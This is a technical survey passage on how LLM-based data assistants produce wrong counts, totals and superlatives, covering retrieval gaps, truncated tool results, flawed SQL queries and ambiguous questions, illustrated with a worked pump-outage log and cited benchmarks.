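The predicted columns failed in two ways. Some attributes in the questions had no column, and others had a column with too vague a description, so the model that filled in the table recorded values inconsistently. In a separate test on financial reports, for example, one column was described only as "The capital expenditure of the company", and the table had two entries of 1, one meaning a million and the other a billion. A query for the largest spender would treat the two values as equal. On those reports, the predicted columns scored 23%, compared with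 60% for plain retrieval, though most of those questions need only one document.

Koshorek and colleagues built the hand-made columns in a few hours by prompting a model, which is little work for a gain of 38 points. But the test was favorable to these columns, because they covered every attribute in the questions and each hotel page had started out as a row in a table. Users of a real assistant will eventually ask about something that has no column.

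In a second test, systems had to find the average number of goals per tournament from Wikipedia's pages on the 22 men's World Cups from 1930 to 2022. The right answer is 123.64. The retrieval system found figures for 13 tournaments, added them up to 1,739 and divided by 13, giving 133.8. The division was correct, and if the figures were too, the nine missing tournaments averaged only about 109 goals, so leaving them out raised the average. The system that filled the input with text saw eight tournaments and gave 119.25.

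Public data can hide this fault because a model can often answer without the records. On the World Cup questions as a whole, o3 scored 71% with no documents, slightly more than the 68% it scored with retrieval and an instruction to use only the retrieved text. A vendor's demonstration on well-known data is therefore weak evidence of how well the assistant will answer questions about a company's own outages.

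*ScalableRAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several systems on the same hotel pages, all using GPT-4.1. Retrieval of 100 short passages scored 14%, an agent that could search repeatedly scored 22%, and the system with predicted columns scored 47%, close to its original result. The paper's own agent writes a search pattern, and software applies it to every page and saves the matching pages as a named set. The agent can then narrow the set or extract a number from each page in it, and a program computes the count or maximum. This agent scored 56% with no preparation of the pages and 62% with a light index, although the 95% confidence interval for the 56% score overlaps the one for the system with predicted columns. On a smaller collection of 50 hotels, removing the named sets cut the agent's score from 72% to 38%. It could still search with patterns but could no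 longer store a complete set and calculate on it.

### Why retrieving more passages did not help

An obvious remedy is to raise *k*. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, tested it with AGGBench, a benchmark of counting questions about research papers, such as how many datasets researchers use for a certain task. The error is the difference between the model's count and the true one, as a share of the true one. With GPT-4o-mini and plain retrieval, on the smaller version of the benchmark, the results were:

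| Passages retrieved | Relevant passages found | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2% | 46% | 50% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 60% | 43% |
| 20 | 9.3% | 104% | 44% |
| 50 | 7.2% | 186% | 50% |

An undercount can be wrong by at most 100%, when the model answers zero, so a mean error of 186% means that some overcounts were very large. The steady median suggests that they came from a minority of questions. A passage can mention several datasets, so 50 passages on related topics give the model many more chances to count something that doesn't qualify. Retrieving more passages added overcounts without fixing the omissions.

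Finding nearly all the evidence did not make the counts accurate either. Zhu and colleagues also turned database tables into text and asked counting questions about them. DeepNote, a system that searches in several rounds, found 83% of the relevant passages at the lowest setting and 97% at the highest, but its mean error was 43% at both.

Zhu and colleagues' own agent filters the whole collection and can undo a filter that removed too much. On the smaller version of AGGBench, it found 62% of the relevant passages and was off by 2.7 items on average, compared with 3.5 for plain retrieval. But after they added thousands of unrelated passages, its mean relative error was 86%. Plain retrieval's was 53%, even though it found less than 1% of the evidence. More than half of the benchmark's true counts are five or lower, so a system that has found almost nothing can get close with a low guess. A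 builder who measures only the error could approve such a system.

AGGBench has no superlative questions. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) include them in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, which tests systems on counting, ranking and maximum or minimum questions about more than 2,000 résumés. The best existing retrieval system scored 1.5 out of 100 for the overlap between its answers and the reference answers, and their own system scored 6.6. They attribute the low scores partly to splitting documents into passages, which can separate a value from the thing it belongs to. For example, an outage report might name the pump on its first page and give the duration on its last. If the search finds only the last page, the model gets the 240-minute duration without the name of the pump.

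### When code runs on part of the table

When a model writes a database query, the calculation is sure to include every record only if the database does the calculation. For example, if the query groups a log of 5,000 outages by pump and sums the minutes, the database reads all 5,000 and returns one row per pump. If the query returns the individual outages and the model adds up the minutes in Python or in its reply, a limit of fewer than 5,000 rows leaves some outages out of the totals.

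Such limits are common. Google Cloud's *Conversational Analytics API known limitations* lists a maximum of 1,000 rows per query for several of its databases. If a table holds 5,000 outages in no particular order, the same *k*/*N* calculation gives a 20% chance that the longest is among the 1,000 rows returned. In *Only 10 rows returned when using Agent with tool SQLTools*, a user of the agent toolkit Agno reported that its SQL tool returned ten rows by default. The reply suggested stating the number of rows in the question or the agent's instructions, but someone who asks for the longest outage does not know how many rows the agent needs.

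A product connected to a database may also read only part of it. According to a forum answer to *how to enable copilot agent to query large dataset* (2026), when a database serves as a knowledge source, Microsoft's Copilot Studio samples up to 2,048 rows per table, turns them into text and retrieves from that text. In a table of 20,000 rows, about 90% would be unavailable to the model. The answer recommends connecting the database as a tool instead, so that the agent can query it.

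The software around the model may also shorten a result after the query has run correctly. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that looks for the causes of computer faults in system logs. In 720 runs, the software cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length, although the longest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's input limit. In one log from a real deployment, the cut removed all 128 records of the kind that held the evidence. Every shortened result was also an invalid data file, so a program reading it would have stopped with an error, but a language model can continue with the incomplete text.

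Some agent frameworks make similar cuts. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven and found that langchain-core had a function that kept only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and that smolagents deleted the middle of any output over 20,000 characters.

It is less clear how often this leads to wrong answers. In a controlled experiment, the agent named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without, but it needed 28% more tool calls with them. The culprit was the busiest process, so it appeared at the top of every sorted table, and the cuts removed the bottom. On the log from the real deployment, where the culprit did not stand out, the agent was right in none of 5 runs with the cuts and 3 of 6 without. Sorting a result from largest to smallest before it is shortened therefore protects the answer to a superlative question, provided the sort uses the right measure,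 but it does not protect a count or a sum.

Many tools return only the first page of results. For *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate the source code of 418 lookup tools. About two in five of the tools for general use that cap their results did not indicate that more records existed. For instance, the payment company Stripe's interface returns a flag when there are more customers to list, but a tool built on it drops the flag. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has no field for marking a result as partial. The paper also cites a study of logs from one MCP service in which no agent requested a second chunk of a result.

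A preview can cause the same fault even when the code has access to every record. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a framework in which an agent can write code to work on a table of several million rows, while its prompt contains only a fixed-size preview. This design is sensible as long as the answer comes from the code. If the model reads the longest outage off the preview instead, its answer is based on only a few records.

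### Comparing records used with records matching

Two numbers expose most of these faults: how many records the answer used, and how many match the question. For pump A's total downtime, the second number comes from a short query:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM outages WHERE pump = 'A';
```

It returns 4, so if the model added up three durations, one is missing. In the World Cup example, the retrieval system's working included 13 tournaments, and anyone who knew that the collection held 22 could have rejected the average without checking any of the goals.

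*Extending ResourceLink* (2025) builds this comparison into MCP tools. The tool sends the model a preview, typically of 10 to 100 records, and runs a separate count with the same filters and joins as the original query. Both must also respect the user's permissions, or the numbers will differ for reasons unrelated to missing data. *Agent execution limits*, from the documentation for the workplace search product Glean, mentions tools that return a total so that the agent can say how many records matched and how many it loaded. An agent that tries to load the rest page by page may hit Glean's cap on tool calls, so it is better to compute the sum with a single database query.

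Newer models are better at using a reported count of matches. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to act on a record, such as cancelling a reservation, when two records matched the description. When the search showed one record but reported two matches, 36 earlier agents still acted on the record they saw in 54% of runs. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and never acted on the first one alone. Without the count, those same models acted on the record they saw in 93% to 100% of runs. The task was to choose a record, not compute a total, but the results suggest that a builder gains more from a tool that reports the number of matches than from a stronger model with a tool that omits it.

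Software often can't count matching documents exactly, because no query can list every report that describes a pump failure. It can still compare the number of documents it searched with the number that supplied a value. Hasson and colleagues' system reports both numbers whenever it extracts a field. It also marks a partial preview as inexact and prevents the agent from counting it. If a tool gives no total, a result of exactly 10, 25 or 1,000 rows has probably hit a limit. A builder can check by requesting one row more than the assistant will use. If the extra row arrives, the result is incomplete.

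An answer can be right despite a mismatch. If the database sorted all 5,000 outages by downtime and returned the top 25, the longest is among them. Errors can also remain when the numbers match. The total of 385 minutes includes all four of pump A's records, but one of them is a duplicate. And if the model filtered on the wrong pump, a count with the same filter will still match.

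## Generated queries that run and return the wrong answer

When a database computes the answer, no record gets lost in a long prompt or missed by a search, but the query can still sort, join or filter the records wrongly. The database then returns a wrong result with no error. Each fault below produces a believable answer on the outage log. The examples use PostgreSQL unless they name another database, and the totals include both W7 and W8.

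### Text and blanks in sorting

Spreadsheet exports often store numbers as text. If `downtime_min` is a text column, the database compares its values character by character, as a dictionary does, so '95' comes after '240' because 9 comes after 2. This query asks for the longest outage:

```
SELECT record, pump, downtime_min
FROM outages
WHERE downtime_min = (SELECT MAX(downtime_min) FROM outages);
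```

The query returns W1, a 95-minute outage on pump A. Replacing `downtime_min` in the last line with `CAST(downtime_min AS integer)` converts the text to numbers, and the query then returns W2 and W3, with 240 minutes each.

Storing numbers as text is more likely to produce wrong superlatives than wrong totals. PostgreSQL can find the maximum of a text column but cannot sum one, so a query for total downtime would stop with an error. SQLite, a small database built into many applications, converts the text and returns the right total. The fault also goes unnoticed as long as all the values have the same number of digits, because the maximum is then correct.

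*Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) classifies 4,602 wrong queries from four systems into 27 types of error, including sorting numbers as text. Asked for the fastest racing driver, one system ranked a lap speed of '91.610' above one of '257.320'. Shen and colleagues also mark the benchmark's reference answer to that question as incorrect.

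Blanks cause trouble even in a proper number column:

```
SELECT record, pump
FROM outages
ORDER BY downtime_min DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

PostgreSQL sorts `NULL` as larger than any number, so a query for the longest outage returns W5, whose length is unknown. SQLite sorts `NULL` as the smallest value, so the same query returns W2 or W3, but a query for the shortest outage returns W5 instead of W6. Adding `WHERE downtime_min IS NOT NULL` fixes the problem in both databases.

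Adding up the minutes first does not always help. Pump B's only outage in April is W5, so its April total is `NULL`. A PostgreSQL query that ranks the pumps by April downtime, highest first, therefore puts pump B ahead of pump A with 30 minutes and pump C with 15. If the assistant passes on only the pump's name, the reader cannot tell that its total was blank. `ORDER BY total DESC NULLS LAST` puts pump A first, although W5 may have lasted longer than 30 minutes.

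### Joins that repeat rows

Suppose the site also has a table named `parts`, with one row for each spare part, its cost and the outage it was for. Technicians used three parts for W2, two for W5, one each for W1, W4 and W7, and none for the others. A manager asks which pump had the most downtime and what its parts cost:

```
SELECT o.pump, SUM(o.downtime_min) AS downtime,
       SUM(p.cost) AS parts_cost
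FROM outages o
LEFT JOIN parts p ON p.record = o.record
GROUP BY o.pump
ORDER BY downtime DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

`LEFT JOIN` keeps outages that have no parts. But it also pairs W2 with each of its three parts, so W2 appears in three rows and the query counts its 240 minutes three times. Pump B's downtime becomes 720 minutes, more than pump A's 385. The cost of the parts is correct because each part appears only once, and a manager who checks that figure against the invoices will probably trust the downtime figure too.

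The correction is to add up the parts for each outage before joining:

```
LEFT JOIN (SELECT record, SUM(cost) AS cost
           FROM parts GROUP BY record) p
  ON p.record = o.record
```

Each outage now appears once, and the query returns pump A with 385 minutes. A shorter alternative, `SUM(DISTINCT o.downtime_min)`, can give the wrong total because it counts each value only once, even when different outages share it. For the whole site it gives 510 minutes instead of 880, partly because W2 and W3 both lasted 240 minutes.

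Repeated rows don't change a maximum. They pull an average toward the outages that needed the most parts, and they inflate counts. For example, this query is meant to find the pump with the most outages that needed parts:

```
SELECT o.pump, COUNT(*) AS n
FROM outages o
JOIN parts p ON p.record = o.record
GROUP BY o.pump
ORDER BY n DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query returns pump B with 5, which is the number of parts rather than outages. With `COUNT(DISTINCT o.record)`, it counts outages and returns pump A with 3. Shen and colleagues found the same mistake in a chemistry database, where systems asked for the number of molecules with a triple bond counted the bonds instead.

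Both faulty queries give correct answers until an outage needs a second part. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes ReViSQL, a method for training models to write queries, and reports how often such lucky matches occurred in a trial of ordinary training. A program checked the generated queries whose results matched those of the reference query and found that about a third were not equivalent to it. One of these averaged the prices of order lines instead of order totals, and it matched only because each of that customer's orders had a single line. A query that passes a test on March's data can therefore return the wrong total for April.

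A join condition or subquery can also hide a mistake that should have caused an error. Here is another way to count the outages that needed parts:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM outages
WHERE record IN (SELECT record FROM parts);
```

The right answer is 5. Suppose, though, that the column in `parts` is named `outage_id` and the model wrongly guessed `record`. SQL lets a subquery use columns from the outer query, so `record` refers to the outage's own number. The condition is then true for every outage, and the count is 8. If the model had written `parts.record`, the database would have returned an error. Shen and colleagues found a case of this mistake too.

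### Filters and dates

Suppose W3 was a drill in which staff cut the power to test the backup supply, and a `status` column marks it as 'test'. The site does not count drills as outages. A query that doesn't filter out drills returns 3 outages for March when the answer is 2. Leaving out the filter also raises pump C's total downtime from 15 minutes to 255.

Adding `AND status <> 'test'` excludes the drills, but it also excludes any outage with no status. In SQL, a comparison with `NULL` is neither true nor false, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows for which the condition is true. If staff fill in the column only for drills, the count for March drops to zero. `AND status IS DISTINCT FROM 'test'` keeps the rows with no status and returns 2.

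A filter can also use a value that isn't in the column, such as 'motor fault' when the log has 'Motor fault'. PostgreSQL then counts zero outages. An agent may treat the zero as suspicious and look for the cause, but may find only part of it. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question about how many women opened bank accounts at a branch in Jesenik. The generated query had the town's name without its capital letter and 'Female' where the column had 'F', so it returned zero. Correcting both values gives 23, which looks reasonable, but the right answer is 26. The query also matched client numbers with account numbers, which are unrelated.

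Date filters often lose the last day of a period. Suppose the log stores the start of each outage in a column `started_at`, with the time of day, and W7 and W8 both have 2 p.m. on 6 May. Someone asks which pump had the most downtime from 1 March to 6 May:

```
SELECT pump, SUM(downtime_min) AS total
FROM outages
WHERE started_at BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-05-06'
GROUP BY pump
ORDER BY total DESC
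LIMIT 1;
```

The database reads '2026-05-06' as midnight at the start of that day. W7 and W8 drop out, pump A's total falls from 385 minutes to 125, and the query returns pump C with 255. The safe form sets the end as the start of the next day:

```
WHERE started_at >= '2026-03-01'
  AND started_at < '2026-05-07'
```

Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, put a rule like this in the prompt of an assistant for Chicago's crime records. `BETWEEN` includes the last day when a column holds only dates, but if someone changes the column to include times, the same query can miss almost all of that day. A monthly count then loses about 3% of its records if they are spread evenly, which is too little for most readers to notice.

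### Similar tables and columns

Suppose the outage log has a further column, `duration_min`, for the minutes that technicians spent on the repair. It adds up to 210 for pump A, 380 for pump B and 25 for pump C. The name fits a question about how long a pump was down, and a model might well write:

```
SELECT pump, SUM(duration_min) AS total
FROM outages
GROUP BY pump
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

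This query returns pump B with 380 minutes. With `downtime_min`, it returns pump A with 385. The figures are so close that someone who vaguely remembers the right number would probably accept the wrong one.

Benchmark databases contain many pairs of columns that are easy to confuse. In a motor racing database used to test ReViSQL, one column named `points` holds the points from a single race and another holds the running total for the season. A query that adds up the running totals counts the points from the first race again for every later race. *DexterSQL* (2026) gives a medical example in which the model took a diagnosis from the examinations table instead of the patients table.

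A model can choose the right column and still misunderstand what the column measures. ReViSQL's model computed an average price per item as `SUM(Price)/SUM(Amount)`, but `Price` was already the price of one unit. For ten units at $2 and one at $5, that formula gives $0.64, while the correct one, `SUM(Price*Amount)/SUM(Amount)`, gives $2.27.

Companies also have many tables that look alike. Xu and colleagues quote an OpenAI employee who spends "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, since only some include logged-out users. Anthropic (2026) reports that its own data assistant's most common failure by far is not connecting a phrase such as "revenue for product X" with the one correct table, column and definition, usually because several candidates look plausible.

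### What the model cannot see

Before writing a query, a model usually receives each column's name and type, perhaps a description, and a few sample values. ReViSQL, for example, supplies three randomly chosen values for any column that has no description. If one outage in a hundred is a drill, marked 'test' in the `status` column, three random values from that column include 'test' only about 3% of the time. A blank is just as unlikely to appear if one value in a hundred is missing.

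An agent that can run its own queries before answering can discover much of what the samples leave out, because the facts are in the database. It can look up whether a column holds text, count the blanks, and check whether any outage has more than one part, but it has to initiate these checks itself.

Other facts aren't in the database. No query can show that the site leaves drills out of its figures, or that its managers mean `downtime_min` when they say "down". According to Xu and colleagues, a table's real meaning lies in the code that fills it, so their agent also reads that code. InfoQ's *从AI取数到智能分析* (2026), a Chinese account of one company's data assistant, reports that the first version had only table descriptions and wrote queries that ran but computed the wrong thing. Fewer than 40% of its answers were right, even on a simplified test, though many of its queries also failed outright.

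*PremiseSQL* (2026) tested models on questions with faulty or missing premises. In 72.6% of the failures it analyzed, the main cause was that the model filled in what the question had left out without saying so. Stronger instructions to question the premise made this less common, but a larger share of the remaining failures then came from models reading too much into the schema or a few examples.

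Anthropic's experience suggests that wrong answers come more from missing facts about the data than from poor SQL skills. On its internal tests, Claude answered at most 21% of questions correctly without written guidance, and more than 95% with files covering the tables, definitions, required filters and working steps. The working steps may account for some of that gain, but they alone did not stop accuracy from falling from about 95% to 65% within a month as the data changed and the files became outdated.

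### Which errors have become rare

The clearest comparison between two models comes from Shen and colleagues. They ran the same system with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases with a reference query for each. Both models are now old, but the pattern is useful:

| Error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid SQL, or a table or column that doesn't exist | 96 | 17 |
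| Wrong table | 87 | 10 |
| Filter on a value the column doesn't contain | 59 | 26 |
| Other wrong filter conditions | 64 | 42 |
| Wrong output columns or formulas | 115 | 84 |
| Wrong thing counted | 10 | 7 |
| Ascending sort with blanks | 2 | 5 |

Errors that stop a query from running fell by more than four fifths, while miscounts and the other wrong filter conditions each fell by about a third. The improvement in choosing tables may not carry over to company data, because the part of BIRD used in the test has only 11 databases, whereas OpenAI's agent must choose among 70,000 datasets.

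*DRL* (2026) classified 471 failed queries from GPT-4o. More than half (254) had the wrong meaning, for example because of a bad join, filter or grouping. Another 68 had the wrong sort order or lacked a row limit, errors that matter most for superlative questions. Only 47 named a column that didn't exist.

Newer systems can fix nearly all of the errors that a database reports. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used the database's error messages to fix all but one of the failed queries, excluding those that timed out. This process did not fix queries that confused similar column names, because they produced no error message.

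Rao and colleagues tested an assistant that used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 96 questions about 8.6 million crime records. With a one-sentence prompt, an average of 31.6 queries per run failed to execute, mostly because the model left out the quotation marks required around column names, and 4.8 ran but returned a wrong result. After the researchers added explicit rules to the prompt, an average of 1.0 failed to execute and 5.6 ran but returned a wrong result. Queries that ran but returned a wrong result rose from 13% to 85% of all errors, although their number barely changed.

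A version that checked each query and retried after an error repaired all 160 queries that had failed the check, but it still returned between 4.0 and 6.4 wrong results per run, depending on the prompt. One wrong query returned 23 as the number of districts without a homicide, which is the total number of districts in the table. The reference answer was 4.

A very accurate system makes different kinds of errors. After training, ReViSQL's model matched the human score of about 93% on corrected versions of BIRD. Of its 64 remaining failures, 44 came from questions with more than one reasonable reading. The other 20 were real mistakes, and 12 of those came from misinterpreting the table's contents, mostly by omitting a necessary filter. For example, one query failed to exclude rows that were not schools from a table of schools. Only 5 of the 20 were faults in joins, grouping or output.

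Invalid SQL is therefore a minor risk for a current model with good access to the database, and the model can find most text columns and blanks. It can still miss problems that are visible in the data. In a test from *TrustDABench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 added up two conflicting entries for the same product and presented the total as definitive. Errors from unwritten exclusions and competing definitions are likely to last longest, because even a better model needs a source for that information.

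### When the query is right and the sentence is wrong

After the database returns a result, the model usually puts it into words and can change the number. In one run by Rao and colleagues, the query correctly returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the written answer gave 2,158,806. They checked 849 answers to questions whose result was a single whole number of at least 1,000, and only 399 (47%) repeated the number exactly.

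The share of answers with the exact number rose abruptly during the experiment, from 20% of the first 560 to all of the remaining 289. Rao and colleagues had not changed their code. The company hosting the model may have changed how it ran, but the researchers could not confirm this. A site that tested its assistant only in the later period would have found no copying errors, and could not have ruled out their return.

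A difference of 91 in two million arrests hardly matters, but a model that alters digits could just as well turn 385 minutes into 835. Summaries can also leave out relevant rows. The model that wrote the answers saw only the first ten rows of each result, while reference results had as many as 77. If the query doesn't sort its result, the pump with the most downtime may not be among those ten.

Rao and colleagues propose having a program check that every number in the answer also appears in the query result. This would catch the altered arrest count. But if a query for the longest single outage returns "pump C, 240 minutes" and the model writes that pump C had the most downtime, at 240 minutes, the answer would pass because 240 appears in the result.

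## Questions that have more than one correct answer

A query can be correct and still answer a question the user did not mean to ask. If a manager asks which pump was down longest, meaning total downtime, a correct query for the longest single outage may return the wrong pump. The question leaves an open choice between two or more results, each right under one reading, whereas an error is wrong under every reading. A better query fixes an error, but settling an open choice requires knowing what the user meant, which may not be recorded in the database.

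### Any of the three pumps can come first

In the outage log, pumps B and C tie for the longest single outage at 240 minutes. An assistant that names only pump B is correct if one answer is enough, but a manager deciding which pump to overhaul would want to know about pump C too.

For total downtime, pump A leads with 385 minutes if W7 and W8 both count. W8 is an accidental duplicate of W7, but the assistant has only the two identical rows, which could also record two breakdowns on the same day. Without W8, pumps A and C tie at 255 minutes. Pump B has 240 recorded minutes plus the unknown length of W5, so it exceeds that tied total if W5 lasted more than 15 minutes.

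Pump B has the highest average downtime per outage, 240 minutes, if the query skips the blank, as SQL's `AVG` does. If the blank counts as zero, pump B's average falls to 120 minutes and pump C has the highest, at 127.5. Only "Which pump had the most outages?" has a stable answer. Pump A has four records, or three without the duplicate, and the other pumps have two each.

Some of this uncertainty is about facts that somebody at the site may be able to find out, such as whether W8 is a duplicate and how long W5 lasted. Whoever computes the figure still has to decide whether to name every tied pump and what to do with a blank that nobody can fill in.

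### Five common choices

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, collected open choices from questions that a model had got wrong on BIRD and on Spider, an older benchmark of database questions. They then built 204 tests around such choices. Five kinds cover all but one of the tests, and each can occur in the outage log:

| Choice | Question | One answer | Another answer | Tests |
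|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of averaging | What was the average downtime? | 125.7 minutes, across all outages with a recorded length | 154.6 minutes, as the average of the three pumps' averages | 61 |
| Counting unit | How many motor failures were there? | 2 outages | 1 pump | 47 |
| Inclusive limits | With 240 minutes as the cutoff, how many outages were serious? | 2, if exactly 240 is enough | 0, if it is not | 42 |
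| Missing values | What was pump B's average downtime? | 240 minutes | 120 minutes | 29 |
| Ties | Which pump had the longest outage? | B | B and C | 24 |

The average rental price per day for a set of films depends on the level of averaging. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2.00. Dividing the average price ($6) by the average duration (four days) gives $1.50, because this method gives longer rentals more weight. A customer comparing films would probably want $2.00, while $1.50 is what the shop earns per rented day if it rents out each film once.

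The choice can reverse a ranking. Xu, Lin and Ma show real results for three age ratings in a sample film database. Films rated G are the most expensive of the three when the query averages daily prices ($0.668) and the cheapest when it divides the averages ($0.597).

A well-known economics study of public debt averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. It found that the economies of high-debt countries shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. With corrected data and equal weight for each year, they grew by an average of 2.2%.

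### How often models mention the choice

The tests, called SpecBridge, distinguish a model that can't compute a reading from one that can but doesn't mention it. Each test has three requests that differ in one phrase. For the films, two specific requests each spell out one of the methods, and the open request asks only for the "average rental price per day".

All three requests come with the same instructions to write a query, briefly state any important assumption the request does not settle, and write queries for any other reading it supports. Running the queries shows whether they are right, and a judge model decides whether the explanation includes the choice between readings. A wrong answer to a specific request means the model failed to compute that reading. If the model gets both specific requests right but returns only one reading for the open request, it failed to report the other.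 Raising the choice on a specific request is a false alarm.

A program generated the underlying queries on 12 databases, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the requests. Two of the researchers reviewed 307 candidate tests without seeing any model's results and kept 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. They then dropped tests involving kinds of choice that existing benchmarks nearly always settle the same way, which left 204.

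Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna answered between 80% and 98% of the specific requests correctly. They did much worse on open requests. In tests where a model could compute both readings, Sonnet returned both 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Across all 204 tests, the models at least named the choice 38% to 70% of the time.

When a model missed one reading of a question, it could usually answer correctly if asked for that reading alone (72% to 94% of these cases, depending on the model). The original prompt had invited the models to give alternatives, so an assistant without such a prompt would probably report even fewer readings.

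Ties were the worst case. Sonnet returned both readings in 68% of the tests on the level of averaging and 43% of those on counting units, but in only 1 of 22 on ties. The models saw descriptions of the tables but not the data, so they would have had to anticipate the tie. An assistant with database access can avoid the problem by returning every record with the top value.

A model that queries a table with code will miss a tie if the code returns only one row. Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues (2026), in *The Problem of Ambiguity in Table Question Answering*, wrote 300 ambiguous questions about 20 tables. Some involved ties, and others involved unclear columns or missing units, such as a salary with no currency or pay period. With the table in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected the ambiguity in 52 of the 300 questions, the most of any model tested. When it wrote code instead,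 it detected 15. A model that reads the table directly at least has both tied rows in its input.

When a question has two readings, asking the same model several times rarely produces answers that reflect both. On 55 SpecBridge tests, the answers to five separate queries to the same model included both readings at most 14 times. Five identical answers are therefore weak evidence that a question has only one reading.

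Ambiguity can also lie in the grammar or in a vague word. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) is a benchmark of such questions. In "drills and outages longer than an hour", the limit may apply to both or only to the outages. "Which faults did every pump have?" may mean the faults that all pumps share or a list for each pump. Xu, Lin and Ma gave each of their four models 120 of the benchmark's ambiguous questions. Even when a model could answer every unambiguous version, it returned all the readings only 12% to 28% of the time. Lack of ability explained more of the misses here, since the models could compute only 49% to 66% of the readings they missed.

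### When the other reading counts as wrong

BIRD gives a model no credit for a valid interpretation that differs from its reference query, or for mentioning that one exists. To see how much this matters, Xu, Lin and Ma rewrote the reference queries for 664 questions to follow another interpretation. The answer changed for 156 of them, about one in ten of the questions in BIRD's full development set.

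The four models answered 137 questions whose answer depends on which of two readings is used. For 79 of them, the reading that BIRD's reference answer doesn't use was confirmed to be valid. On those 79, the models scored 25% against BIRD's references and 57% when either reading counted as correct. On 17 questions, all four models used the reading that BIRD didn't. One of these is "Who is the tallest superhero?", where two heroes tie but BIRD's answer includes only one.

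Some of BIRD's reference answers look more like mistakes than valid interpretations of the question. One question asks how many patients with a certain diagnosis have a normal protein level. The reference answer is 780, which is the number of lab records, while the number of patients is 37. It is hard to imagine that anyone asking this question would want the number of records. Part of the gain from 25% to 57% may therefore come from correcting errors in the benchmark.

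Accepting both readings would also have little effect on a model's total score. The 79 questions are about a twentieth of the development set, so the average score would rise by less than two points. The effect could be much larger on a site's own questions if many of them are about "the worst" or "the longest" of something. Conventions also differ between benchmarks, especially on ties, so a high score on one does not show that the model will choose the reading a particular company uses.

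### Asking the user

An assistant can ask what the user means before it answers. Li, Gong and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), using Claude Opus 4.8 as both the assistant and the simulated user. Their 171 requests, adapted from BIRD, were missing an average of 3.6 pieces of information each, and the assistant could solve all of them once it had every piece. It got 22.8% right without asking anything and 74.3% right when it could ask freely, which it did with 2.3 questions per request.

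Accuracy rose further with more questions, to 64.9% when the assistant was told to ask two and 88.9% when it was told to ask ten. But in the ten-question version, an average of 2.9 questions concerned unimportant points and 1.8 were ones the user could not answer, which few managers would accept when deciding which pump to repair.

The assistant also tended to stop asking too early. When Li and colleagues told it to plan its questions in advance, it planned 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3. In the version that could ask freely, 40.4% of all answers were correct even though the assistant had not asked about every ambiguity. In those cases it had guessed correctly, and the same guess would have been wrong for a user with a slightly different intention.

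The proposed remedy, PlanPool, keeps the planned questions in a list outside the conversation. The assistant can't submit its final query until it has asked or deliberately removed each one. The share of requests where the assistant didn't ask about an ambiguity and answered wrongly fell from 17.0% to 8.2%. This took 4.2 questions per request. Accuracy rose to 81.3% on these requests but stayed at 67.1% on a second, larger set.

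Many clarifying questions are unnecessary because the reply would not change the result. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a shop with three completed orders, worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no recorded amount. Total revenue is $100 with or without the pending order, because SQL skips the blank. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, including the order raises the total to $150, so it matters whether the user wants pending orders counted. If the user says they don't count, nobody needs to look up the missing amount.

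AskWise pairs each reading of the question with each plausible correction of the data and runs a query for each combination. It asks about a choice only after finding two combinations that differ in just that choice and give different answers. It answers once all the remaining combinations agree.

The same procedure works for total downtime in the outage log. Suppose that W5 lasted either 0 or 60 minutes. If W8 is a real outage, pump A comes first in both cases, because W5 would have to last more than 145 minutes to put pump B ahead. If W8 is a duplicate, pumps A and C tie when W5 is 0 minutes, and pump B comes first with 300 minutes when W5 is 60. The assistant should therefore ask about W8 first, and about W5 only if W8 is a duplicate.

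In simulated tests on sales data, with 16 combinations per task, AskWise asked about 0.8 questions per task and always reached the right answer. Asking about everything took four questions, 79% of which were irrelevant. Answering from a single query without asking was wrong in 580 of 1,920 cases. AskWise had to run an average of 13 or 14 of the 16 queries, which could be slow on a large database. Its perfect score also depends on the correct combination being among the 16 and on the user answering truthfully.

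### What vendors document

Snowflake's Cortex Analyst checks each question with a classifier and rejects those it classifies as ambiguous (Snowflake, 2024). For example, it rejects "What was the best product last year?" if the semantic layer has several measures that could define "best". The user then gets a list of similar questions that the assistant can answer. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, a reply contains either a query or suggested questions, never both. The document's sample reply with a query begins with "We interpreted your question as", so the user can see which interpretation the assistant used.

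Refusing to answer a vaguely worded question is reasonable, but refusing doesn't help with ties. The classifier runs before any query, so it can't detect that pumps B and C both had a 240-minute outage.

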